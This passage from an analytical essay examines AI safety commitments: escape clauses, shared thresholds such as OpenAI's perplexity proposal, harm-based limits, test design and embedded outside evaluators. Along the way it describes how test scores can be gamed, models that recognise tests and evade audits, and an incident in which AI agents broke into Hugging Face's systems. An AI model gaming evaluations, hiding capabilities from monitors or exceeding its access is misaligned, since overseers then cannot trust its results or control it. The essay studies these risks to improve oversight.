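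|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 50 | 40 | Yes | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 200 | 88 | Yes | Pauses | Goes ahead |
| No exception allowed | 104 | Yes | Pauses | Pauses |

A penalty of 200 works best here because the developer still has a reason to prepare and skips the pause only when pausing would do harm. Any penalty between 100 and 400 would have the same effect.

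The row with a penalty of 50 is close to Karnofsky's view of embarrassment. Any penalty above 37.5 makes the developer prepare, so a roadmap can still produce real work without the threat of a pause. But a penalty of 50 won't stop a developer whose safeguards have failed, which is the case that worries the critics.

Lohmann assumes that the government can see the crisis as clearly as the banker can, and that it cannot avoid the penalty for overruling the banker. Neither assumption fits a voluntary safety framework well. To use its old escape clause, Anthropic would have had to admit the danger and lobby for regulation. But its board could also rewrite the policy, so making an exception could never be much harder than rewriting it.

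### Exceptions that outsiders cannot check

*Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (Canzoneri, 1985) examines what happens when only the central bank knows whether an exception is justified. The bank has its own forecast of how much money people will want to hold, which the public cannot see. If inflation then turns out high, the public cannot tell whether the bank made an honest mistake or deliberately created inflation to boost employment.

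One remedy is for the public to lose trust in the bank for a while whenever inflation goes above a certain level, whatever the bank's explanation. This can keep the bank honest, but it also punishes a bank that merely made a bad forecast. The public has to react even if it believes the bank was honest, because otherwise the bank could cheat and blame a bad forecast. Canzoneri assumes that nobody can verify the forecast afterwards. An outside reviewer with access to the private evidence could do so at least partly, which would reduce the need to punish honest mistakes.

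A developer that says its rivals are close behind is in the bank's position. It may be worse off, because it does not know how close they really are either. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether its conditions about competitors apply.

A short calculation shows how quickly unverifiable exceptions can use up trust. Suppose outsiders think a developer is 80 per cent likely to be honest. An honest developer would claim an exception 10 per cent of the time when a promise became costly, and a dishonest one 50 per cent of the time. After one claim, the chance that the developer is honest is

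$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 44\%.$$

This supports the critics' claim that people will trust the next promise less, even if the exception was justified. It does not show that Anthropic should have kept its old promise, because a developer that kept an unworkable promise until the last moment and then broke it might have lost even more trust.

### A minimum with freedom above it

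*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) examines how much freedom to give a central bank that knows more than the public but is tempted to create too much inflation. Under fairly general conditions, the best rule is a cap on inflation. The bank may choose any inflation rate below the cap without having to prove that its private information justifies the choice.

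The equivalent for an AI developer tempted to move too fast is a minimum wait. Suppose the best delay before releasing a model is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 days, and only the developer knows which. Left to itself, the developer would release the model some number of days too early. The table gives the average squared error in days, which counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones.

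| Rule | Developer prefers 10 days too few | 20 days too few | 30 days too few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides freely | 89 | 311 | 600 |
| Always exactly 30 days | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Best minimum, with freedom to wait longer | 78 | 222 | 300 |

The best minimum is 10 days in the first case, 20 in the second and 30 in the third. A developer with a mild bias keeps most of its freedom, but one with a bias of 30 days would never choose to wait longer than the minimum, so the minimum becomes a fixed rule. Athey and colleagues similarly conclude that the stronger the temptation to inflate, the less freedom a central bank should have.

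Their result requires that everyone knows which way the bank is tempted, that outsiders can see what it does, and that somebody can enforce the cap. The first condition seems reasonable for a company in a race, and the second is met because a waiting period is easy to observe. The third is not met. Anthropic's 14-day wait and its promise not to weaken its biological and chemical weapons protections have the right form, but the company sets both minimums itself and can lower them.

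### The Bank of England's 7 per cent

In August 2013 the Bank of England, under its new governor, Mark Carney, set a threshold with published exceptions. It said it did not intend to raise interest rates from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent. It wanted households and businesses to borrow and spend without fearing an early rate rise. Unemployment was then 7.8 per cent, and the Bank expected it to take about three years to fall to 7 per cent.

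The Bank also said the guidance would lapse if the Bank forecast inflation of 2.5 per cent or more in 18 to 24 months, if the public started to expect higher inflation in the medium term, or if the Bank's financial stability committee judged that low rates were creating a danger it could not contain by other means.

None of these happened, but unemployment fell to 7.1 per cent within months. Employers were hiring quickly while output per worker stayed weak, so the economy still had more spare capacity than the unemployment rate suggested. In February 2014, before the official figure had reached 7 per cent, the Bank replaced the threshold with a broader description of spare capacity and said that any rises would be gradual. The escape clauses had covered the dangers the Bank foresaw, but not the possibility that the unemployment rate would stop indicating spare capacity as it had when the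 Bank chose it.

The Bank kept its promise. It had said that it would reconsider interest rates when unemployment reached 7 per cent, not that it would raise them automatically, and it did not raise them until November 2017. Anyone who had borrowed in 2013 because they expected low rates got them for longer than promised. Anthropic, by contrast, gave up the action that people relying on its policy expected.

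## Would a threshold shared by all developers be easier to keep?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made some of their promises depend on what their rivals do. If one threshold applied to every developer, they would have less need for such conditions. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 agreed to have thresholds, but each set its own levels and responses. In 2026, researchers and company leaders proposed common limits.

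A shared limit would make it cheaper for each developer to stop. In the earlier example, a company facing a $300 million delay gains by keeping its promise only if the chance of discovery is above 30 per cent. Suppose $200 million of that cost comes from customers who leave for rivals that don't wait. If the rivals have to wait too, the delay costs $100 million, and the company gains by keeping its promise if the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent. A shared pause would also remove the main objection to pausing alone, that less careful developers would carry on.

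However, a cheaper pause gives developers less reason to prepare. For example, the developer with an 80 per cent chance of reaching a threshold could spend 30 on safeguards to avoid a pause that costs 100. If all developers have to stop together and the pause costs it only 35, its expected loss from being unprepared is at most 28, so it would not spend the 30 even if enforcement were certain.

One remedy is to let each developer continue once its own safeguards are ready. An unprepared developer would then fall behind its prepared rivals, so it would again lose close to 100 by pausing. That restores the reason to prepare, but also much of the temptation to break the rule, so somebody would have to enforce the rule.

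### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Experiments on climate change suggest that groups are more willing to keep to a common limit when their members know more precisely where disaster begins. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that fear of a known threshold made cooperation to avoid it virtually certain. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when people did not know where the threshold was.

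Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty it takes. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and give them to the group. Every chip given earned each member €0.05. If the group gave fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. (A separate €20 that nobody could spend on chips ensured that no one ended up out of pocket.)

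The students first proposed a group target and said how much they would each contribute, but neither was binding. They then contributed, and a computerised wheel picked the threshold from a range they had known from the start. The average threshold was always 150 chips, and only the width of the range differed.

| Possible threshold | Groups, out of ten, that made sure of avoiding disaster | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
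|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the other six groups still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. With the wider range of 140 to 160, no group avoided it.

The theory predicts a break at about this point. Imagine that everyone else is giving enough to make the group completely safe, and one student considers keeping back an expensive chip. This saves her €1 but loses her the €0.05 she would have earned from it, so she gains €0.95. If the possible thresholds cover a range of $R$ chips, one missing chip raises the chance of disaster by $1/R$. She therefore gives the chip only if

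$$\frac{15}{R} \geq 0.95, \qquad\text{or}\qquad R \leq 15.8.$$

Keeping the chip saves her €1. With a range of 10, it also costs her €1.50 in expected losses, so she gives it. With a range of 20, it costs her only €0.75, so she keeps it, although this costs the group €8. In the first case, the students only need to trust one another, because nobody gains by cheating if the rest cooperate. In the second, each student gains by giving less, whatever the others do, which economists call a prisoners' dilemma.

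AI developers are probably too uncertain about where the danger begins for fear of disaster alone to keep them to a shared threshold. They could agree on an exact number, but nobody knows whether the danger begins just below it or far above it. Going slightly past the number would seem to add little risk and might win a large lead. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the range is this wide, the parties need enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

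Enforcing a shared limit requires either a precise measure or a heavy penalty. Suppose a developer gains 0.95 for each small step past the limit, and a regulator imposes a penalty of 15 if it detects a breach. If measurement error is spread evenly over more than 15.8 steps, the developer gains by going slightly past the limit. Doubling the penalty doubles the range of error the rule can tolerate.

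The students played once, for small sums, and could not punish one another. A handful of AI companies that watch each other for years might cooperate better, though they also have far more to gain by cheating. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews this research, people still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

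### A limit based on predicting text

In a post published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers share limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Developers begin building a language model by training it to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Let $p_i$ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over $N$ tokens, its log-perplexity is

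$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

and its perplexity is $e^{\ell}$. Lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The table gives OpenAI's approximate figures. The third column converts them into the typical (geometric average) probability the model gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

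| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Abilities that Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Major mathematical results |
| Next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities have come mainly from progress on this one measure, perplexity. Developers have to keep replacing ordinary tests as models master them, but he expects perplexity to stay informative. It would also reflect pretraining advances made by either people or AI systems. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of such advances as soon as 2027, and that research on monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

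He wants developers to commit to staying behind a first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone", such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. In the window from 0.68 to 0.70, he expects models to be harder to audit and better at recognising tests, so he wants developers to agree on how to test such models before anyone first uses them. He does not say that the first limit should be in this window. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, points out that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

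Each developer would have a reason to prepare if the milestone required it to show that it could monitor its own models. If one company's breakthrough in monitoring let everybody continue, each could leave the expensive research to the others.

### Noise and gaming in perplexity

Random error should be easy to control, because testers can average over many tokens. Suppose the values of $-\ln p_i$ have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error is 0.015, almost as wide as Pachocki's window. With a million, it is 0.0015. Real tokens depend on their neighbours, so testers would need more text than this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI used a small set of test data and that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of its graph was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible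 but doubts it.

The choice of text is a bigger problem. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code because it relies on those numbers most in its own work, but outsiders cannot verify them, as the Greek news site Infocom reported. A model trained on more code of a similar kind would also score better without necessarily being more capable in general. Pachocki admits that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

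Even on the same text, two developers' scores may differ because their models use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.76. The terms in the sum add up to 760. Another model gives exactly the same probability to the whole passage but splits it into 1,100 tokens, so its score is

$$\frac{760}{1100} \approx 0.69.$$

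A model that splits a passage into more tokens would be inside the next window even though it predicts the passage no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that this would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because its models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They have a point, since dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score. But Davidmanheim thinks that a company acting in good faith would not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

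Adjusting for tokenisers would not stop a developer from deliberately raising its model's log-perplexity to stay within the limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could do this with only a trivial loss of useful ability. A crude way would be to have the model always give a 10 per cent probability to a nonsense token that never appears. Every real token would then get nine-tenths of its former probability, which would add $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$ to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.69 would appear to be at about 0.80, and the developer could undo the change by ignoring the nonsense token. An auditor who saw the model's probabilities would easily catch this, but might miss subtler changes to the training data. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks perplexity is otherwise harder to game than most measures.

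The most serious weakness is that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, nearly all of the company's progress in between came from training after pretraining, and a limit based only on perplexity would hardly have registered it. Stein-Perlman asks whether OpenAI means to allow all such later training. Pachocki would presumably point to the "other measurements" he wants to use alongside perplexity, but he does not name them.

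A drop in perplexity also matters more when the score is already low. No model can predict text perfectly, so the score has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.93 would remove about 15 per cent of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 37.5 per cent. Developers that spaced successive limits evenly would therefore allow a larger jump in ability each time.

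METR's Ajeya Cotra nonetheless called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around, according to Mowshowitz. Another METR employee thought limiting perplexity was better than limiting computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's head of AI said different companies' scores are not directly comparable, PYMNTS reported. Mowshowitz wants every company to publish its scores anyway. Outsiders could follow each company's progress from one model to the next, even if they could not compare scores across companies.

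Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The same difficulty made the students' cooperation collapse. Developers could measure perplexity to two decimal places and still not know whether a dangerous ability would appear at 0.74 or 0.66.

### The announcements of 30 November

Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI published a broader statement, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said these limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improved. They also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They want the test for the first threshold to be whether people can still monitor the models, because monitoring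 has become harder as models have grown more capable.

The statement cites OpenAI's pause in September as a costly decision made without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. This is a good argument for a shared rule, but the statement gives no numerical threshold, deadline or enforcer, so no one could yet use it to show that a company had gone too far. It calls perplexity, combined with other evaluations, the most promising basis for standards, and accepts that applying them will take some judgment.

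Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had published an essay with more on enforcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted to slow AI development but rejected stopping or pausing it as "both infeasible and undesirable". He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on using AI to build its successors, and control of the overall pace.

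Under Amodei's proposal, regulators could block a model's release as well as its training or use inside the company, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The part of the proposal closest to a shared threshold would block models that reached certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This would add the penalty that a voluntary limit lacks, but Amodei left the thresholds for a government agency to set.

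The essay also proposed that all frontier developers wait longer than the 14 days Anthropic had adopted for itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and decides which work qualifies. Outsiders therefore need to know what the model did during the 14 days as well as when the period ended.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was not caused by an incident or a credible concern about one, and that he would extend it if safety and security were not good enough by then. Mathur reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems. Anthropic seems to have used the time to prepare, which a threshold commitment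 should encourage, though it had not tied the delay to a public threshold.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic lost by delaying. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or will see when the training begins. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The delay is more likely to have been real because a false statement to investors could have had legal consequences, but the earlier disclosure also means that the delay was not a new concession. Anthropic released two models on 9 November, so the delay did not hold back the products it was selling.

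The proposed law would not bind Chinese developers. WPXI reported that Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their pace, American companies could stop together for perhaps 6 to 12 months before they lost their lead. A shared American threshold would therefore greatly reduce the competitive harm of a short pause but help less with a long one.

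In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the American lead leaves more room for caution than Amodei suggests. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if all relevant parties joined. If Amodei objected to a pause only because rivals would continue, a strong enough agreement would remove his objection. But Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely, so he might oppose even a universal pause.

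Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic had earlier lobbied for much less than Amodei proposes in his essay. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if it showed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

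### Thresholds based on expected harm

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum threshold for all developers and a shared way of measuring it, while leaving each company free to set stricter thresholds. They base the minimum on harm rather than perplexity, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. They argue that when thresholds are hard to compare, a company can adopt a weak one and still claim to be as careful as its competitors, which then face pressure to weaken theirs.

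For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they calculate the expected harm from each kind of attack as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts a year, $P$ the chance that one succeeds and $h$ the harm it then does. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with the model and without it.

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million. If a publicly available model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4 per cent, the expected harm rises to $60 million, of which the model adds $40 million. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. A factor of 0.2 for access limited to vetted customers would reduce it to $8 million, and a factor of 1.5 for publishing the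 weights would raise it to $60 million. Under a common threshold of $30 million, the developer could give the model to vetted customers without further safeguards but could not offer it to the public.

Estimated financial harm measures what people care about much better than perplexity does, but the inputs to the estimate are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised those losses by 1 per cent might add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, so two developers could apply the same threshold honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

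Errors also multiply when an attack has many stages. If each stage of a ten-stage attack has an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole attack has about an 11 per cent chance. At 90 per cent per stage, the overall chance is about 35 per cent. A modest error in testing each stage can therefore more than triple the estimated harm. Anterola and colleagues say their values for success rates, numbers of attacks and release conditions are illustrative and should be replaced with expert estimates and better data.

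They think a common cybersecurity threshold is feasible at about the level OpenAI calls High, since Google's threshold describes roughly the same harm. They found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level in the Google and Anthropic frameworks they compared, and no cybersecurity threshold in Anthropic's. Under those frameworks, a rival with a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would not have had to match OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026.

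For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, for example, the results were compatible with AI slightly hindering novices and with it more than doubling their success. Developers could still agree to add safeguards whenever they cannot rule out that their AI would give serious help, but each would have to judge for itself when that was the case.

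Anterola and colleagues treat automated AI research differently, because it could worsen many dangers without leading to one particular kind of attack. They propose measuring how fast AI is progressing, establishing the normal trend, and checking whether a new model breaks it. They say this would cover the existing thresholds of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The normal trend would be as hard to estimate as it was for Anthropic. A shared baseline might be just as wrong, but no company could revise it alone when its own model came close to breaking the trend.

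## Which designs hold up when the measure is flawed?

Even if every developer accepted the same threshold, the measurements would still be noisy and biased, and developers or models could game them. A better-designed commitment can limit the damage, but each of the main design choices has a drawback. Most help with one kind of error and do little about the others.

### Letting doubt trigger the response

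A commitment can take effect unless the developer shows that its model has not reached the threshold, which would turn the precaution that Anthropic and OpenAI took into a rule. Under such a rule, an inconclusive test counts against release, so noise and weak tests are less dangerous.

It is hard to show that a model lacks an ability. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), METR's policy director explained that testers must set harder and harder tasks until the model starts to fail, because only failures reveal an upper limit. He worried that companies' reports tended to explore what a model could do without establishing what it could not do.

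Suppose the threshold is again 50 per cent on 100 dangerous tasks. The developer needs a score of 41 per cent or less to be 95 per cent confident that the true level is below 50 per cent. With 400 tasks, any score below 46 per cent is enough. A developer with a harmless model therefore gains by paying for the larger test. It would have much less reason to measure well if an unclear result let it go ahead.

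The drawback is false alarms, which become more common as models improve. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025). If every new model triggers the response, the test result no longer affects what the developer does and the response becomes permanent. That is bearable only while the response places little burden on the developer. Painter expected that developers would eventually have to show that their monitoring and controls worked, instead of arguing that their models lacked dangerous capabilities.

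Shifting the burden of proof also doesn't stop a developer from getting a low score by testing badly. Kasirzadeh recommended the shift and also wanted a way to hold developers accountable for classifying a dangerous model as safe.

### Using several measures

Suppose a developer has three tests with independent errors. Each test misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and flags 10 per cent of harmless ones.

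| The response starts if | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test, chosen in advance, is positive | 20% | 10% |
| Any of the three is positive | 0.8% | 27% |
| At least two are positive | 10% | 3% |
| All three are positive | 49% | 0.1% |

Requiring two positive tests out of three misses fewer dangerous models and raises fewer false alarms than relying on one test, provided the tests' errors are independent. It also makes gaming harder, because a developer has to distort two tests. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If half of each test's misses come from a shared fault, such as the model recognising all three as tests, even acting on any single positive result would miss about 10 per cent of dangerous models.

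The measures should therefore be of different kinds. Painter suggested basing some thresholds on how people use the models, or on reports of incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, showed what OpenAI's agents could do to a real company's systems. But an incident may reveal a danger too late to prevent harm, and a developer that has to respond to incidents has less reason to look for them.

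### Secret tests and fixed protocols

Keeping test tasks secret prevents a developer from training its model to fail them, and a model from memorising the answers. *Scale Evaluation*, a page advertising Scale AI's private tests, argues for secrecy on public leaderboards, where companies want high scores. The same reasoning applies to tests of dangerous abilities, where companies may want low scores.

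Secrecy prevents outside experts from judging whether the test tasks resemble the real danger. Testers usually have to send the tasks to a model on the developer's own computers, so they should treat each task as usable only once. Secrecy also doesn't help against weak elicitation, or against a model that can recognise a test it has never seen.

A protocol fixed in advance protects against choices made after seeing the results, such as a developer running five equally good tests and relying on the lowest score. The protocol has to specify the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the effort testers will put into elicitation. It also has to specify how they will count cheating, since METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on that.

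A rule set in advance can still be wrong. METR already had a usual rule for handling cheating, but still did not trust the number that rule produced. A fixed protocol can also become outdated within months, so developers could allow changes as long as an outsider records them before anyone runs the test.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have no product launch to protect, so they are less likely to test weakly or report selectively, and they may notice a broken promise. How much they help depends heavily on their access. METR says its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as an audit. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, nondisclosure agreements covered the work, METR had no right to publish its findings, and nobody formally expected those findings to affect a release.

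Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether a company monitors all its uses of a model, or how its staff respond to an alarm.

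In September 2026, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

The companies and evaluators then disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control in early October. The companies feared evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic answered that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but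 that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, and it is new to this role. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

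On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and assess its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

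Apollo's terms are the best documented. It is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats its right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

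Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

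Staff may also hesitate to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

An evaluator's right to publish matters as much as its access. If an evaluator would notice 80 per cent of breaches but could publish only half of what it noticed, the public would learn of 40 per cent. In the earlier example, the company gains by keeping its promise only if the chance of discovery is above 30 per cent, and a little more redaction would bring the chance below that.

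None of the four assessments gives an outsider the power to declare that a model has reached a threshold. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on LessWrong, argues that independent evaluators should have this power. That would remove the developer's most direct way of avoiding its promise, but a developer would be unlikely to give an evaluator this power and also let it publish everything.

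Rivals could also test each other. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models and published the results in parallel (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). A rival has good reason to look hard for faults, although it might also exaggerate them. Companies will be much less willing to share models before release, when a threshold matters most.

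### Small steps up and a harder way back

If a developer's only commitment is to pause at a single threshold, it has a very strong incentive to keep its measured results below that threshold. OpenAI already spreads the burden over two levels, High and Critical. Kasirzadeh recommends releasing a model in stages, starting in a very limited and tightly controlled setting and widening access only after each stage has produced evidence of safety.

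Suppose a pause that costs 100 is replaced with three responses costing 10, 30 and 60, each starting at a higher score. If gaming the test costs 10, a developer just above the lowest threshold gains nothing from gaming it, but one just above the highest can still save 60. Graduated responses also reduce the loss from a false alarm, and, as Schelling observed, people find small penalties easier to believe.

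But a company may take the easy steps and keep finding reasons to postpone the hard one. A new model may also skip past a threshold, as the ratings of many failing banks did, so a model that crosses two thresholds at once should trigger both responses.

Once a response has begun, a developer has reason to keep testing until it gets a score that lets it end the response. A model with a true level of 52 per cent has about a 35 per cent chance of scoring below 50 per cent on 100 new tasks. If the developer may test it five times, the chance of at least one score below 50 per cent rises to about 88 per cent.

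A stricter rule for lifting the response can prevent this. If the developer gets one retest, on 400 new tasks, and the model must score below 46 per cent, the same model has a less than 1 per cent chance of passing. A harmless model with a true score of 40 per cent would pass about 99 times out of 100. The main drawbacks are the larger test and the delay for a harmless model that set off a false alarm.

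More often, a developer will want to lift the response because its safeguards are ready, although the model is as capable as before. An outsider should then check the safeguards before work resumes. The decision should not be left to the developer, as it was in OpenAI's 11-day pause. There is little evidence yet of how a stricter rule would work at an AI company.

### What the law adds

All these designs depend on the company's willingness to follow them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026), they must also report critical safety incidents to the state and publish information about each new model, and the law protects whistleblowers. The law does not require an outside audit, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per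 violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same model, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to follow their own frameworks and, with some exceptions, to have independent outsiders help evaluate their models. Under the AI Act, the largest developers can be fined up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

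These penalties have very different effects. The table adds each one to the $1 billion that a known breach would cost the company in the earlier example, assuming a turnover of $20 billion.

| Largest fine for one breach | Chance of discovery above which keeping the promise pays |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| $1 million | 29.97% |
| $3 million | 29.9% |
| 3 per cent of turnover, or $600 million | 19% |

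The American fines hardly matter by themselves. The legal duty may still discourage breaches, because breaking the law can frighten customers and investors more than changing a voluntary policy does. Outsiders can also cite the duty when they criticize a company.

OpenAI had said in its Frontier Governance Framework, which California's AI safety law covers, that it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found no such tiers for three releases, including GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

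The Midas Project could make this allegation because OpenAI's promise was easy to check. If the company had written that it would "consider loss-of-control risks where appropriate", the missing tiers would not have shown that it broke its promise. A law that lets companies write their own rules and punishes them for breaking those rules therefore gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague rules.

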